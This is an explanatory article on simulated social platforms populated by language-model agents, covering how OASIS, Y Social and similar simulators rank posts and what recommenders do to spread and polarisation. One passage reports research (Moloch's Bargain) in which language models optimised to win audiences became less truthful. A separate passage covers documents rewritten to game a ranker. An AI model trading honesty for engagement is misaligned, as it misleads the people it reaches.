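# Simulated Social Platforms with a Recommender: What Ranking Does to the Results

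## What is a simulated social platform, and what does its ranker do?

A simulated social platform is a program that imitates a network such as X or Reddit, with language models in place of the users. Each simulated user, or agent, has a prompt containing a persona with an age, a profession, political views and perhaps a few hobbies. The agent reads a feed of posts and chooses an action, such as liking a post, reposting it, following its author or doing nothing. Researchers use these platforms to study how opinions, rumours and hostility spread, and to test designs that no company has built.

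On most real platforms, an algorithm called the ranker, or recommender, scores posts and selects which ones each user sees and in what order. The ranking objective is whatever the score rewards. On X, the objective is engagement, meaning countable reactions such as likes, comments, reposts and follows. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that a new version of X's algorithm, which X's engineers described in January 2026, pools posts from followed accounts with posts from the wider platform and orders them all by predicted probability of engagement. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which orders posts only by time, newest first.

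### One step of the simulation

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that works in a fairly typical way and can run up to a million agents. Time advances in three-minute steps. At each step, the program randomly chooses which agents are online, using each agent's probability of being active in that hour of the day. The researchers estimate an agent's 24 hourly probabilities from a real user's posting history when they have one.

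The ranker scores the platform's posts and stores the highest-scoring ones for each agent in a table. When an active agent refreshes its feed, the server draws a random subset from that table, looks up the full text and puts it into the agent's prompt. The prompt describes the model as a Twitter or Reddit user, gives it a self-description, and lists the actions it can take. The platform has 21 actions, but experiments often allow far fewer. The experiment on the spread of rumours allowed only liking, reposting, following and doing nothing. The prompt also includes the advice that most of the time a user just looks. The model replies with a reason and the names of one or more actions, in a machine-readable format.

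The server then carries out the actions. A like adds a row to the table of likes, a follow changes the network, and a log records every action the agent takes. The ranker uses that log when it next fills the agent's table, so the agent's reactions affect its later feed. Such a set-up is a closed loop. *POSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator of public opinion, describes the same loop, in which the feed shapes what agents do and their new posts and reactions change later recommendations.

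Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Y Social*, built a similar platform that runs in one-hour steps. An active agent first receives a list of actions and an instruction to pick one at random. If it picks reading, the ranker produces a shortlist of posts, the program selects one at random, and the model answers YES, NO or NEUTRAL when asked whether it likes the text. The persona therefore probably affects how an agent reacts more than how often it reads or writes.

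### How one early like changes what others see

An exposure here means one showing of one post to one user. In a hypothetical example, a ranker orders posts by likes, as OASIS does for posts from accounts an agent follows. Twenty posts are available, none has any likes, and each feed holds five. In the first step, only one agent is online. All twenty posts are tied at zero, so the ranker picks five arbitrarily, and the agent likes one of them.

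In the second step, ten agents are online. The liked post outranks the other nineteen and appears in all ten feeds, so it gets ten exposures. The other nineteen posts share the remaining forty places, or about two exposures each. If agents like one in every ten posts they see, the leading post will get one more like on average, and each of the others about a fifth of a like. The lead grows even though the post may be no better than the others and its early lead came from a tie-break. In a chronological feed, the first like would not have changed how often any post was shown.

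OASIS also shows its agents how many likes a post has, so an early like may attract further approval by making the post look popular. Some designers try to reduce both effects. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a feed that adds random noise to each post's score, drawn separately for every agent, and hides the number of comments on a post so that agents cannot follow the crowd. Rossetti and colleagues give a similar reason for picking one post at random from Y's shortlist.

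Recommendations can remain concentrated despite such measures. In a demonstration of Y with 1,000 agents, growing to 2,000 over 100 simulated days, Rossetti and colleagues found that the ranker favoured fewer than a fifth of the posts, which could collect tens of thousands of recommendations. A recommended post only has a chance of being read, because the agent reads one post from each shortlist. Every agent also had the same popularity-based ranker, and without a comparison run, we can't tell how uneven attention would have been without it.

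### What the ranker controls

A ranker controls which posts are candidates, what order they appear in, and how many appear. Studies often change more than one of these at once and attribute the result to "the algorithm", which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result.

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) compares three platforms that differ in which posts are candidates for the feed and how the ranker orders them. All three have the same 500 agents, each following 30 others and more likely to follow those who are politically similar. On the first platform, the candidates are posts from followed accounts, ordered by likes plus comments. The second uses the same order but draws on everybody's posts. The third also draws on everybody's posts but orders them by likes from members of the party opposed to the author's. This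 is a bridging ranker, which favours posts expected to foster understanding between opposed groups. Comparing the second and third platforms isolates the effect of the ranking objective, whereas the first and third differ in both the objective and the candidate pool.

Candidate rules can be easy to miss. In Y's demonstration, a post could be recommended for only 36 simulated hours, however popular it was. The feed in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* leaves out any post the agent has already commented on.

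The number of posts shown can matter as much as the score. If the feed is long enough to hold every candidate, the ranker controls only their order. In Y, even the order would then have no effect, because the program picks from the shortlist at random, and a post's rank only affects whether it makes the list. Much the same is true of OASIS, which draws at random from a stored table. A person scrolling a phone, by contrast, is most likely to see the post at the top.

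The researcher chooses all these settings, and those choices can predetermine the result. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026), a study of personality and polarisation, uses a ranker that gives some weight to how close the reader's and author's opinions are. The paper acknowledges that this weighting alone could create echo chambers, so its robustness checks vary the weights and the length of the feed.

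### Where the method came from

Social scientists were simulating societies long before language models existed. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, trace the method to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s, in which individuals' simple preferences about their neighbours produce a segregated city. Such agent-based models spread in the 1990s and stalled after 2010. Critics complained that the agents followed a few if-then rules, modellers chose the rules by intuition, and other researchers could almost never replicate the results, some of which turned out to be caused by software bugs.

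Language models made it possible to build agents that could read, argue and remember. The trend began with a 2023 paper that put 25 of them in a simulated town called Smallville. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that such agents solve the older problem. A language model's reasons for an action are harder to inspect than an if-then rule, and many of the studies they reviewed relied on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. They also point out that a simulation of either kind shows only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, and a different mechanism may be producing it in the real world.

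Most of the early language-model simulators had no ranker. Yang and colleagues compare OASIS with eight predecessors, and only two, RecAgent and Agent4Rec, included a recommender. RecAgent ran five agents, and Agent4Rec simulated film recommendations. S3 and HiSim, the two predecessors that imitated X, had none. The comparison leaves out the three platforms of Törnberg and colleagues, so it somewhat overstates how rare rankers were. Still, their rarity is odd, because rule-based modellers had been putting rankers into their simulations for years, as Rossetti and colleagues document.

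The gap has since narrowed. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists several newer simulators with recommenders, including Unicoon, in which posts spread through both follow links and a recommender, and PolicySim, which adds policies for controlling exposure.

### Why researchers simulate

Studying a real ranker is the obvious way to learn what it does, but platforms have made this harder. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some platform data, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study systemic risks (European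 Commission, 2025).

In practice, getting data under this right has been slow. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a team describes applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened. The reply came in February 2026 and rejected the application on five of seven points. The Commission has also found that X breached its duty to give researchers access to public data, in a decision that Tech Policy Press analysed. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that Musk, X's owner, is trying to overturn the resulting €120 million fine for transparency breaches, and that the United States has said it will join that effort.

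Data alone would not show what a ranker causes. Somebody has to change the ranker, and outsiders can rarely do that. As a workaround, volunteers can install a browser extension that reorders their feed before it appears on screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to this method. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran such an experiment on X with 1,256 participants. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger one across Facebook, X and Reddit, in which 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

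These experiments involve real people, which is a large advantage over any simulation. But an extension works on a feed the platform has already selected. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile political posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds because they couldn't access all the posts on X. A thousand volunteers among millions of users also barely affect which posts succeed, so the people writing those posts don't change what they do. A simulation can change the ranker for everyone and follow the effects over time. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) describes closed-loop simulation as the primary method for studying long-term feedback when online experiments are infeasible.

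### Readers, authors and adapting authors

Whether a simulation captures those consequences depends on what its agents can do. Agents can act as readers, which see a feed and react to it; authors, which write posts; or adapting authors, which also change their later posts based on which earlier ones succeeded. Studies often mix these roles, partly because one agent usually both reads and writes.

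Simulated agents can write posts without adapting them to the ranker. An agent in Y is prompted to write a short text on a topic that interests it, and the prompt includes nothing about how its earlier posts fared. In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, agents choose a news story that suits their persona and comment on it. The researchers state that they did not model users who form a theory of the algorithm and tailor their messages to it, as real creators do. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore* (2026), a study of comment moderation, cites earlier research in which creators who believed that algorithms favour provocation produced more provocative posts, and others kept toxic comments on their pages in the hope of wider reach.

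A simulation can also have authors who adapt to the ranker but no readers. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used web documents instead of social posts. One language model ranked the documents that answer a query. A statistical classifier then identified which five of 25 measurable features best separated the top tenth from the rest, and a second language model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to resemble those at the top. The ranker stayed fixed, and the cycle ran for 20 rounds in each of six subject areas.

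By the end, the rank correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality, as judged by an independent model, had fallen in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. In three of the areas, Gao and colleagues also made the rewriter aim at randomly chosen features. The correlation then fell much less or not at all, so the pursuit of rank, rather than rewriting itself, seems to have caused the drop. The effect is small, though, and average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in one.

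Most simulations with a ranker model readers and authors who do not adapt. They can show how behaviour on the platform changes when the ranking objective changes, say from likes to cross-party approval. A separate group of experiments is about authors who adapt and about harmful optimisation, which means training or selecting content for engagement in a way that also raises falsehood, incitement or other harm. The best-known example is *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper in which language models learned to win over simulated audiences and became less truthful as they did so. It has no ranker. Adding one could increase the harm found in such experiments by giving the most successful falsehoods most of the exposure, and so a larger reward. It could also reduce the harm if the ranking objective favours something that falsehood does not supply.

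## How do OASIS, Y Social and similar simulators rank posts?

Most simulators rank posts with a short formula that a researcher wrote by hand. It typically combines a few quantities, such as a post's age, its likes and its similarity to the reader's interests. Small details can have large effects. In the formula for OASIS's Reddit mode, for example, the position of a plus-or-minus sign determines whether one dislike hardly matters or sends a new post to the bottom.

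### OASIS's X mode

OASIS can imitate X or Reddit and has a different ranker for each. Yang and colleagues modelled the X ranker on the code that X published in 2023, though their version is far simpler. It treats posts from accounts that the agent follows separately from everybody else's. Among followed accounts, the posts with the most likes come first. Every other post gets a score, which is the product of three numbers:

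Score = R × F × S

R = ln((271.8 − age) / 100)

F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(fans + 1))

S = cosine similarity between the post and the agent

R stands for recency. The constant 271.8 is 100 times e, the base of natural logarithms, so R is 1 for a brand-new post. It drops to 0.80 at age 50, 0.54 at age 100 and zero at age 171.8. Past that point R is negative, and a closer match to the reader's interests or a larger following lowers a post's score. The paper doesn't give a unit for age. If age is measured in three-minute steps, this reversal takes more than eight hours of simulated time, which is longer than any of the paper's X experiments. If age is measured in minutes, the longest of those experiments, at 80 steps, would reach it.

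F gives more weight to authors with many followers, to imitate the reach of celebrities. It is 1 for anyone with up to 999 followers, then rises slowly to 1.5 at about 32,000 and 2 at a million. In the experiment on the spread of rumours, each simulation had only 100 to 700 users, so F could exceed 1 only for accounts whose follower counts were carried over from the real X.

S is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, one of the post and one of the agent's profile together with its recent posts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the rumour experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a detailed profile for each agent from the real user's description and earlier tweets.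 The score therefore depends partly on how GPT-3.5 Turbo described the user and how another model encoded that description.

The choice of embedding model matters too. Yang and colleagues use TwHIN-BERT, which its developers trained on more than seven billion tweets. On 28 of the rumours, simulations using either TwHIN-BERT or an ordinary multilingual BERT model reproduced the real spread much better than those using MiniLM. TwHIN-BERT also connected Barry Allen with his superhero identity, The Flash, while ordinary BERT did not.

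Suppose two posts have just appeared. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the agent's interests and an author with 500 fans, so it scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The second has a similarity of 0.5, but its author has 999,999 fans, so it scores 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and ranks higher. It will outrank new posts like the first until its age reaches about 49, when R has fallen to 0.8 and its score is also 0.8.

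A small account can therefore outrank one with a million fans only if its post is at least twice as similar to the reader. The embedding model determines whether this can happen. If a model gave every pair of texts a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9, a fresh post by the larger account would score at least 1.2 and beat every post by a small account, regardless of topic. OASIS now lets researchers use an OpenAI embedding model instead of TwHIN-BERT, and this choice could change how much fame affects the ranking.

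Likes don't count toward the score, so outside the accounts an agent follows, a post that thousands of agents have liked scores the same as one with no likes if age, fans and similarity are equal. Engagement affects ranking only through likes, which raise a post in the feeds of its author's followers, and through new follows, which add to the author's fan count and make the author's posts eligible for more feeds. Liking a post also does little to change which strangers' posts an agent sees, because the agent's embedding comes from its profile and what it has written.

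This matters for anyone who wants to use OASIS to study optimisation for engagement. Yang and colleagues used the interest-based ranker for their largest experiment, in which a million agents received true and false versions of the same news. That ranker did not show posts to strangers because they were getting likes, so this cannot explain any advantage the false stories had.

After scoring posts, OASIS draws at random from each agent's stored list. *Platform*, a documentation page by CAMEL-AI, the open-source group behind OASIS, gives the default sizes for a customised platform. The stored list holds two posts per agent, and each refresh returns one of them. If the list holds the two posts in the example above, the agent is equally likely to see either, and the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 no longer affects which one it sees. The default number of posts from followed accounts is three,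 so most of the feed in an X-like run with these settings would come from the pool that the ranker orders by likes.

The same page lists four rankers: a random one for baseline tests, a Reddit one, a "Twitter" one that personalises by user history, and the TwHIN-BERT one, which is recommended for X-like platforms. Customised platforms use the Reddit ranker by default. If a paper reports using OASIS without naming the ranker, readers can't tell what its ranking objective was.

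### OASIS's Reddit mode

The Reddit ranker ignores who is reading. It gives each post a "hot score" from its votes and its time of posting, and the posts with the highest scores go to everyone. Yang and colleagues print the formula as follows:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u is the number of upvotes, d is the number of downvotes and t is the time of posting in seconds. The constant t₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign function is +1 if upvotes outnumber downvotes, −1 if downvotes outnumber upvotes, and 0 if they are equal.

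The formula works sensibly for posts with more upvotes than downvotes. Its logarithm gives early votes more weight than later ones. Going from 1 to 10 net upvotes adds one point, and going from 10 to 100 adds one more. Being 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) newer also adds one point, so a post with 10 net upvotes ties with one that has a single net upvote but appeared 12.5 hours later.

That balance between votes and recency suits a website where people look at the front page a few times a day. In a short simulation, recency has little effect. Forty steps of three minutes cover two hours, and in that time the time term changes by only 0.16, which is less than the gain from going from two net upvotes to three. The ranker therefore mostly sorts upvoted posts by votes, unless the researcher speeds up the simulated clock. OASIS allows this with a scale factor that converts real time into simulated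 time.

The printed formula treats posts without a net upvote differently from posts with one, because the sign multiplies the time term, (t − t₀) / 45,000. For a post from early December 2026, that term is about 14,720, far larger than any realistic vote term. The table compares the printed formula with a variant in which the sign multiplies the vote term instead and the divisor stays at 45,000.

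| Post | Net votes | Sign on the time term (as OASIS prints it) | Sign on the vote term |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | +1 | 14,720 | 14,720 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 14,720 |
| New | −1 | −14,720 | 14,720 |
| New | −100 | −14,718 | 14,718 |
| One year old | +1 | 14,019 | 14,019 |
| One year old | −1 | −14,019 | 14,019 |

When the time term is multiplied by the sign of the net vote, one net downvote puts a new post at the bottom of the platform. The post ranks below a year-old post with one net downvote because the penalty is larger for newer posts. It also ranks below an equally new post with 100 net downvotes, because the logarithm uses only the size of the net vote, so extra downvotes raise the score. A new post with no votes scores zero, so it ranks below every post with a net upvote. If the feed is short and there are enough upvoted posts, no agent will see the new post and give it a first vote.

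This form predates Yang and colleagues' paper. The programmer alfg's *Reddit ranking algorithm* (2012), adapted from Reddit's code of the time, puts the sign in the same place. Another copy of the Reddit code, in a repository of the open-source graphics project Blender, puts it on the vote term. Both forms have evidently circulated, and a simulator's code may not match the formula in its paper, so anyone planning an experiment with dislikes in OASIS should check which form their version runs.

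The difference matters for one of OASIS's own experiments, on herding, which gives some posts or comments an initial like, others an initial dislike, and the rest neither. If the printed formula then ranks the posts, the three groups start with very different chances of being seen, and their final scores could differ even if agents don't follow the crowd. If the sign were on the vote term instead, the three groups would start level, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

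### The variant with noise

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, which adapts OASIS to compare language models with one another, uses that second form with a smaller divisor:

s = sign(v) × log₁₀(max(|v|, 1)) + (t − t₀) / 800

Here v is the post's likes minus its dislikes. The agents can't vote. They can only write posts, write comments and open a post to read its thread. At the end of each step, the program adds one like to every post that received at least one new comment during that step. Five comments in one step count the same as one, so a post gains more from comments spread over several steps than from a burst in a single step. Nothing adds dislikes, so v can't become negative, and the position of the sign makes no practical difference in this study.

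The divisor of 800 makes recency count for much more than it does in OASIS. A tenfold increase in v offsets about 13 minutes of age, compared with 12.5 hours in OASIS. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* explains that this divisor keeps a post competitive if it receives roughly half a comment per step.

To add its random noise, the ranker draws a number for each post from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and multiplies it by 5. The agent's feed consists of the 20 posts with the highest totals. With this kind of noise, there is a simple expression for the probability that post A ends up above post B:

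P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/5))

The gap is A's score minus B's score before the noise is added. A run lasts 100 steps, so v can hardly exceed 100. If two posts are equally old and one has v = 100 while the other has v = 1, the gap is 2 and the first post ranks higher about 60% of the time. If the first post has v = 10 instead, it ranks higher 55% of the time. A post that is 4,000 seconds newer has a 5-point advantage and ranks higher about 73% of the time.

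Popularity therefore has very little influence on this feed, largely by design. Two other features may matter more than the vote term. First, posts from the agents that an agent has interacted with most appear ahead of the ranked feed, which probably encourages existing pairs to keep talking. Second, the feed is long relative to the size of the network. In the smallest runs, 20 agents each publish one post before the first step, so a feed of 20 can hold every post at the start.

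### Y Social's feeds

In Y Social, Rossetti and colleagues provide five recommenders for posts, all of which return a list whose length the researcher chooses.

| Content recommender | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; it samples recent posts at random |
| ReverseChrono | The newest posts |
| ReverseChronoPopularity | Recent posts with the most reactions |
| ReverseChronoFollowers | Recent posts from the agent's own network, with an adjustable share from outside it |
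| ReverseChronoFollowersPopularity | The same, with the most popular posts first |

The popularity score is the sum of a post's likes and dislikes, so a post with 100 dislikes ranks as high as one with 100 likes, and both rank above a post with few reactions. Of the simple rankers here, this one comes closest to rewarding engagement of any kind, which matters for research on provocation. In OASIS's Reddit mode, dislikes count against a post.

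The recommender also supplies posts when an agent comments, replies or searches. For replies, it selects only from conversations that recently mentioned the agent, and for searches, only from posts with hashtags the agent has used. An agent can therefore see posts that the main feed would not have shown it.

Each agent can have its own recommender, so half the population might get a chronological feed while the other half gets a popularity-based one. Rossetti and colleagues suggest such comparisons, which resemble the A/B tests that companies run. But both halves react to the same posts, so likes and dislikes from agents with the chronological feed influence what the popularity ranker shows the others. Running each feed in a separate simulation avoids this.

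Some of the same researchers later compared seven feeds in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026). Four correspond to recommenders in the table: newest first, most reactions first, and a version of each that fills 60% of the feed from followed accounts and the rest from the whole platform. All seven choose from the posts of the past 72 hours and return ten. The researchers switched off the language model. Agents published, commented or reacted with fixed probabilities and picked a post from the feed at random. This isolates the ranker's effect but removes any response to what a post says.

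Two of the new feeds use collaborative filtering, which recommends things by comparing people's past choices. Both use likes without rewarding popularity as such. The item-based version counts the overlap between posts, meaning how many other agents liked both. If an agent liked post A, and six others liked both A and B, then B ranks above a post with an overlap of two. The user-based version finds agents with a similar history of likes and counts how many of them liked each post the target agent hasn't seen, so three likes from similar agents outweigh 500 from agents with different tastes.

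The last new feed, the Linear Ranker, is the most elaborate. Morini and colleagues cite X's older published code in connection with it, and like a real platform it works in two stages. It first gathers candidates from three pools: the newest posts from followed accounts, the most popular posts on the platform, and the results of user-based collaborative filtering. It then gives each candidate a weighted score:

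Score = 0.28 × recency + 0.25 × followed author + 0.15 × affinity + 0.08 × recent affinity + 0.16 × topic similarity + 0.08 × similar users

Recency decays exponentially with the post's age. The followed-author term is 1 if the agent follows the author and 0 otherwise. Affinity grows with the logarithm of the number of times the agent has liked or commented on the author's posts, and recent affinity is a discounted version of affinity. Topic similarity is the number of topics shared by the agent's interests and the post, divided by the number of topics in either. The last term is higher when many agents with similar likes follow the author.

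The weights add up to 1, so they show which terms matter most if each term runs from 0 to 1. (The paper doesn't give an upper limit for the terms based on logarithms of counts.) A brand-new post from a followed account scores 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.53, even if the topic doesn't interest the agent and the agent has never reacted to the author. A brand-new post from a stranger scores slightly less, 0.28 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.52, even with a perfect topic match and the highest possible similar-users term.

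This score doesn't include likes on the post itself either. Likes can get a post into the candidate pool, but they don't raise its score once it is there. Of the rankers here, the Linear Ranker and OASIS's X mode are built most like X, and in both, the final score for a stranger's post does not include its number of likes.

### Y Social's follow suggestions

A recommender that suggests accounts to follow also shapes the feed, because several of the rankers above prioritize followed accounts. Y has five such recommenders. One is random, and the other four use only the network, not what users have posted.

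Suppose an agent has 20 contacts and the shortlist contains two accounts, one small and one large. The small account has 20 contacts and shares five of them with the agent. The large account has 200 and shares eight. The five contacts shared with the small account have 10 contacts each, and the eight shared with the large account have 1,000 each. Y converts scores into probabilities and uses them to draw an account at random. If the probabilities are proportional to the scores, the five recommenders produce very different results.

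| Follow recommender | What it favours | Small account's score | Large account's score | Chance of suggesting the large account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | equal | equal | 50% |
| Common Neighbours | Many shared contacts | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Jaccard | Shared contacts as a fraction of all the contacts of both | 0.14 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Adamic–Adar | Shared contacts, with less weight for well-connected ones | 2.17 | 1.16 | 35% |
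| Preferential Attachment | Accounts with many contacts | 400 | 4,000 | 91% |

With Preferential Attachment, well-connected accounts keep gaining followers, so feeds that draw on followed accounts will show more and more of their posts. Jaccard favours close-knit groups instead. Researchers can also set how strongly any of these recommenders favours accounts that share the agent's political leaning. A strong setting will tend to produce politically uniform networks, so it would be a mistake to treat that uniformity as a discovery about social media.

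Agents can also follow or unfollow an author after reading a post. In that case the language model makes the decision, so the content of posts has some influence on the network.

### What rankers on real platforms do differently

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the typical pipeline on a real platform. Moderation first removes items in prohibited categories. A candidate generator then narrows the rest to a plausible subset, and a ranker orders that subset, usually by how likely the user is to engage with each item. Finally, the platform often rearranges part of the list to serve secondary objectives. The simulated rankers in this section have no moderation stage or final rearrangement, and only the Linear Ranker has a nontrivial candidate stage.

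The larger difference is that the simulators mostly count what has already happened, such as the likes a post has received from everyone, while a platform like X predicts what one particular user will do next. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a blog post by codepointer, walks through the latest ranking code that X has published. The model in that code, Phoenix, estimates a separate probability for each of many actions, including clicking on a quoted post, following the author, clicking "Not interested", blocking or muting the author, and reporting the post. It also estimates how long the user will look at the post.

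The platform ranks posts by multiplying each of these predictions by a weight and adding up the results, with negative weights for actions such as blocking. The weights determine much of what the ranking favors. In an invented example, a like is worth 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A mild post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10. A provocative post with chances of 8%, 6% and 0.5% scores 0.08 + 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.13, so it ranks higher. If the platform doubles the penalty for a report, the mild post ranks higher, with a score of 0.05 against −0.12.

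None of the simulated rankers can reproduce this choice, because none distinguishes so many reactions. OASIS agents can dislike posts, mute accounts and, since a June 2025 update by Yang and colleagues, report posts, but the published X-mode score has no term for any of these actions. Y's popularity rankers count a dislike in a post's favour. A simulation with such a ranker could easily exaggerate the reach of hostile posts on a platform that penalises blocks and reports. It could also understate their reach if the real platform gives a high weight to angry replies and the simulated one counts only likes.

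In the simulators that rank by likes or votes, early luck can determine how many users see a post. A predictive ranker can put a post with no likes at the top of a user's feed if it predicts that the user will respond. This should weaken the effect of early luck, though some of the effect would return if the model had learned to treat early popularity as a sign of quality.

Time spent on a post is harder to imitate. A person may look at an upsetting post for a minute without touching anything, and X's model tries to predict that time. A simulated user only returns an action, so there is no viewing time to measure. A researcher could ask the simulated user how long it would have looked, but the answer would be a language model's guess about human attention.

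Platforms also train their models on records of what users did, and retrain them as new records arrive. If users begin to respond to a new style of outrage, the predicted probabilities for such posts rise without any engineer changing the code. In OASIS and Y, the inputs to the formulas, such as likes, follows and embeddings, are updated, but the constants stay as the researchers set them. The Linear Ranker, for example, still gives recency a weight of 0.28 on the last of 60 simulated days, regardless of how the agents behave.

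## What changes when recommendations are switched on?

The simplest way to measure a ranker's effect is to run the same simulation with and without it. Without a ranker, posts mostly travel along follow links, from an author to the author's followers and then to the followers of anyone who reposts. Researchers who have made this comparison found that recommendations spread posts further and push opinions further apart. Both results are hard to interpret because switching on a ranker usually gives agents more posts to read as well as different ones.

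### Posts spread further

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 rumours that had spread on Twitter, then reran 28 of them without the ranker. In most of these reruns, the rumour stopped spreading early, after one account with a large following broadcast it. The exceptions were some entertainment topics, where so many fans follow one another that a post can circulate without the ranker.

To score a run, the researchers compare a simulated curve with the real one, such as the number of users who have spread the rumour by each minute:

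Normalised error = √(average of (simulated − real)²) / final real value

Suppose a real rumour reached 50, 80 and 100 users at three successive moments. A simulation that is always 30 users behind has an error of 30/100, or 30%, about the same as OASIS's overall error. If the simulated rumour stalls at 20 users, the gaps are 30, 60 and 80, and the error is about 60%. Dividing by the final real value makes errors comparable between small and large rumours. Yang and colleagues mainly used a minute-by-minute version for the runs without a ranker and for the comparison of embedding models in which MiniLM did badly. This version divides each minute's gap by the final real value, so the stalled rumour's error would climb from 30% to 80%.

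OASIS fits the data better with a ranker, but this is weak evidence that the real rumours depended on one to spread, because at least some of them spread before Twitter ranked its main feed. One of the two datasets behind the 198 rumours was published in 2015, and Twitter introduced algorithmic timelines in 2016 (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*).

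The simulated ranker may instead be making up for gaps in the data. Yang and colleagues looked up the follow lists years after the rumours had spread, by which time some links had probably disappeared. They also took the users from each rumour's real repost tree, so the agents represent people who passed it on. Anything that shows the rumour to more of these agents will tend to improve the fit, whether or not it resembles what happened on Twitter.

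Even with the ranker, the simulated rumours had shorter repost chains than the real ones. Yang and colleagues blame their simplified ranker and incomplete user profiles. Recommendations might also shorten the chains, because an agent that reposts an original post shown by the ranker is one step from the source, however far apart the two accounts are in the network.

In *MIDSim*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to reproduce how posts about a leak of reviewers' identities at the machine-learning conference ICLR spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter from November 2025. The simulator has a social channel (notifications and posts from followed accounts) and an algorithmic channel (recommendations and search results), and they switched off each in turn. On all three platforms, the simulated total of reposts, comments and other responses was closest to the real total with both channels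 on. With only one channel on, the social channel gave the closer total on Weibo, and the algorithmic channel did on RedNote and Twitter.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms have more influence on RedNote and Twitter. The RedNote data contain only about 1.3 follow links per user, partly because the researchers could only use public links, so a simulation without recommendations has few links through which posts can reach users. The Twitter data contain about 24 links per user, but the researchers set the probability of seeing posts from followed accounts to 0.055, against 1 on the other two platforms. The probability for recommendations was 1 on all three. If the social-only run kept the 0.055 setting, it had little chance of doing well. The researchers also appear to have chosen that value to make the full simulation fit. If so, removing either channel would almost inevitably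 make the fit worse.

### Opinions move further apart

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* is the most careful comparison of opinions with and without recommendations. In the main experiment, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues put 100 agents in an artificial network, with five contacts each on average, and had them discuss remote work for 200 steps. At each step, one agent writes a post, and every agent that receives it chooses its new opinion from 11 phrases, ranging from "as strongly against as you can be" to "as strongly in favor as you can be". The program converts these phrases into numbers from −1 to +1.

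There are no likes, reposts or ordered feeds, and the agents don't remember earlier posts. Instead of choosing posts for a reader, the recommender chooses readers for a post, in one of two ways:

- Edge recommendation adds 200 new connections to the network before the first step. It imitates features such as Facebook's "People You May Know".
- Content-exposure recommendation leaves the network alone and shows each new post to four extra agents who are not connected to its author.

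Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues combined each method with two ways of scoring pairs of agents. One is the Jaccard score, the fraction of contacts that the two agents share. The other uses a random walk, which starts at one agent, moves from contact to contact, and has a 15% chance of returning to the start at each step. The walk is more likely to move between agents who agree, because a step has a weight of 1 between agents with the same opinion and 0 between opposite extremes. Agents that the walk visits often therefore tend to be nearby and like-minded.

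The Jaccard score doesn't use opinions, but it is probably higher for like-minded agents too. The researchers divided the network into communities, gave each one an average opinion and drew its members' starting opinions around that average. Agents with many shared contacts will often be in the same community and so start with similar opinions.

The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions, meaning the average squared distance from the mean:

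Polarisation = average of (opinion − mean opinion)²

Polarisation is 0 when all agents agree, even on an extreme view, and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are at −1 and half at +1. The runs without recommendations ended with an average of 0.64, the same as an even split between −0.8 and +0.8, so agents were far apart even without a ranker.

Recommendations raised this figure in all four combinations, and every increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The increases ranged from 0.05 for new connections chosen by Jaccard score (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095) to 0.12 for extra readers chosen by random walk (0.044 to 0.206). An increase of 0.12 is equivalent to moving the two halves from ±0.80 to about ±0.87. Each condition had ten runs, which used the same ten networks and sets of starting opinions as every other condition.

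The agents also moved further from neutrality, as their average distance from the midpoint rose from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. The number of reinforcing interactions, in which a reader on the author's side becomes more extreme, rose from 89 per run to between 142 and 191.

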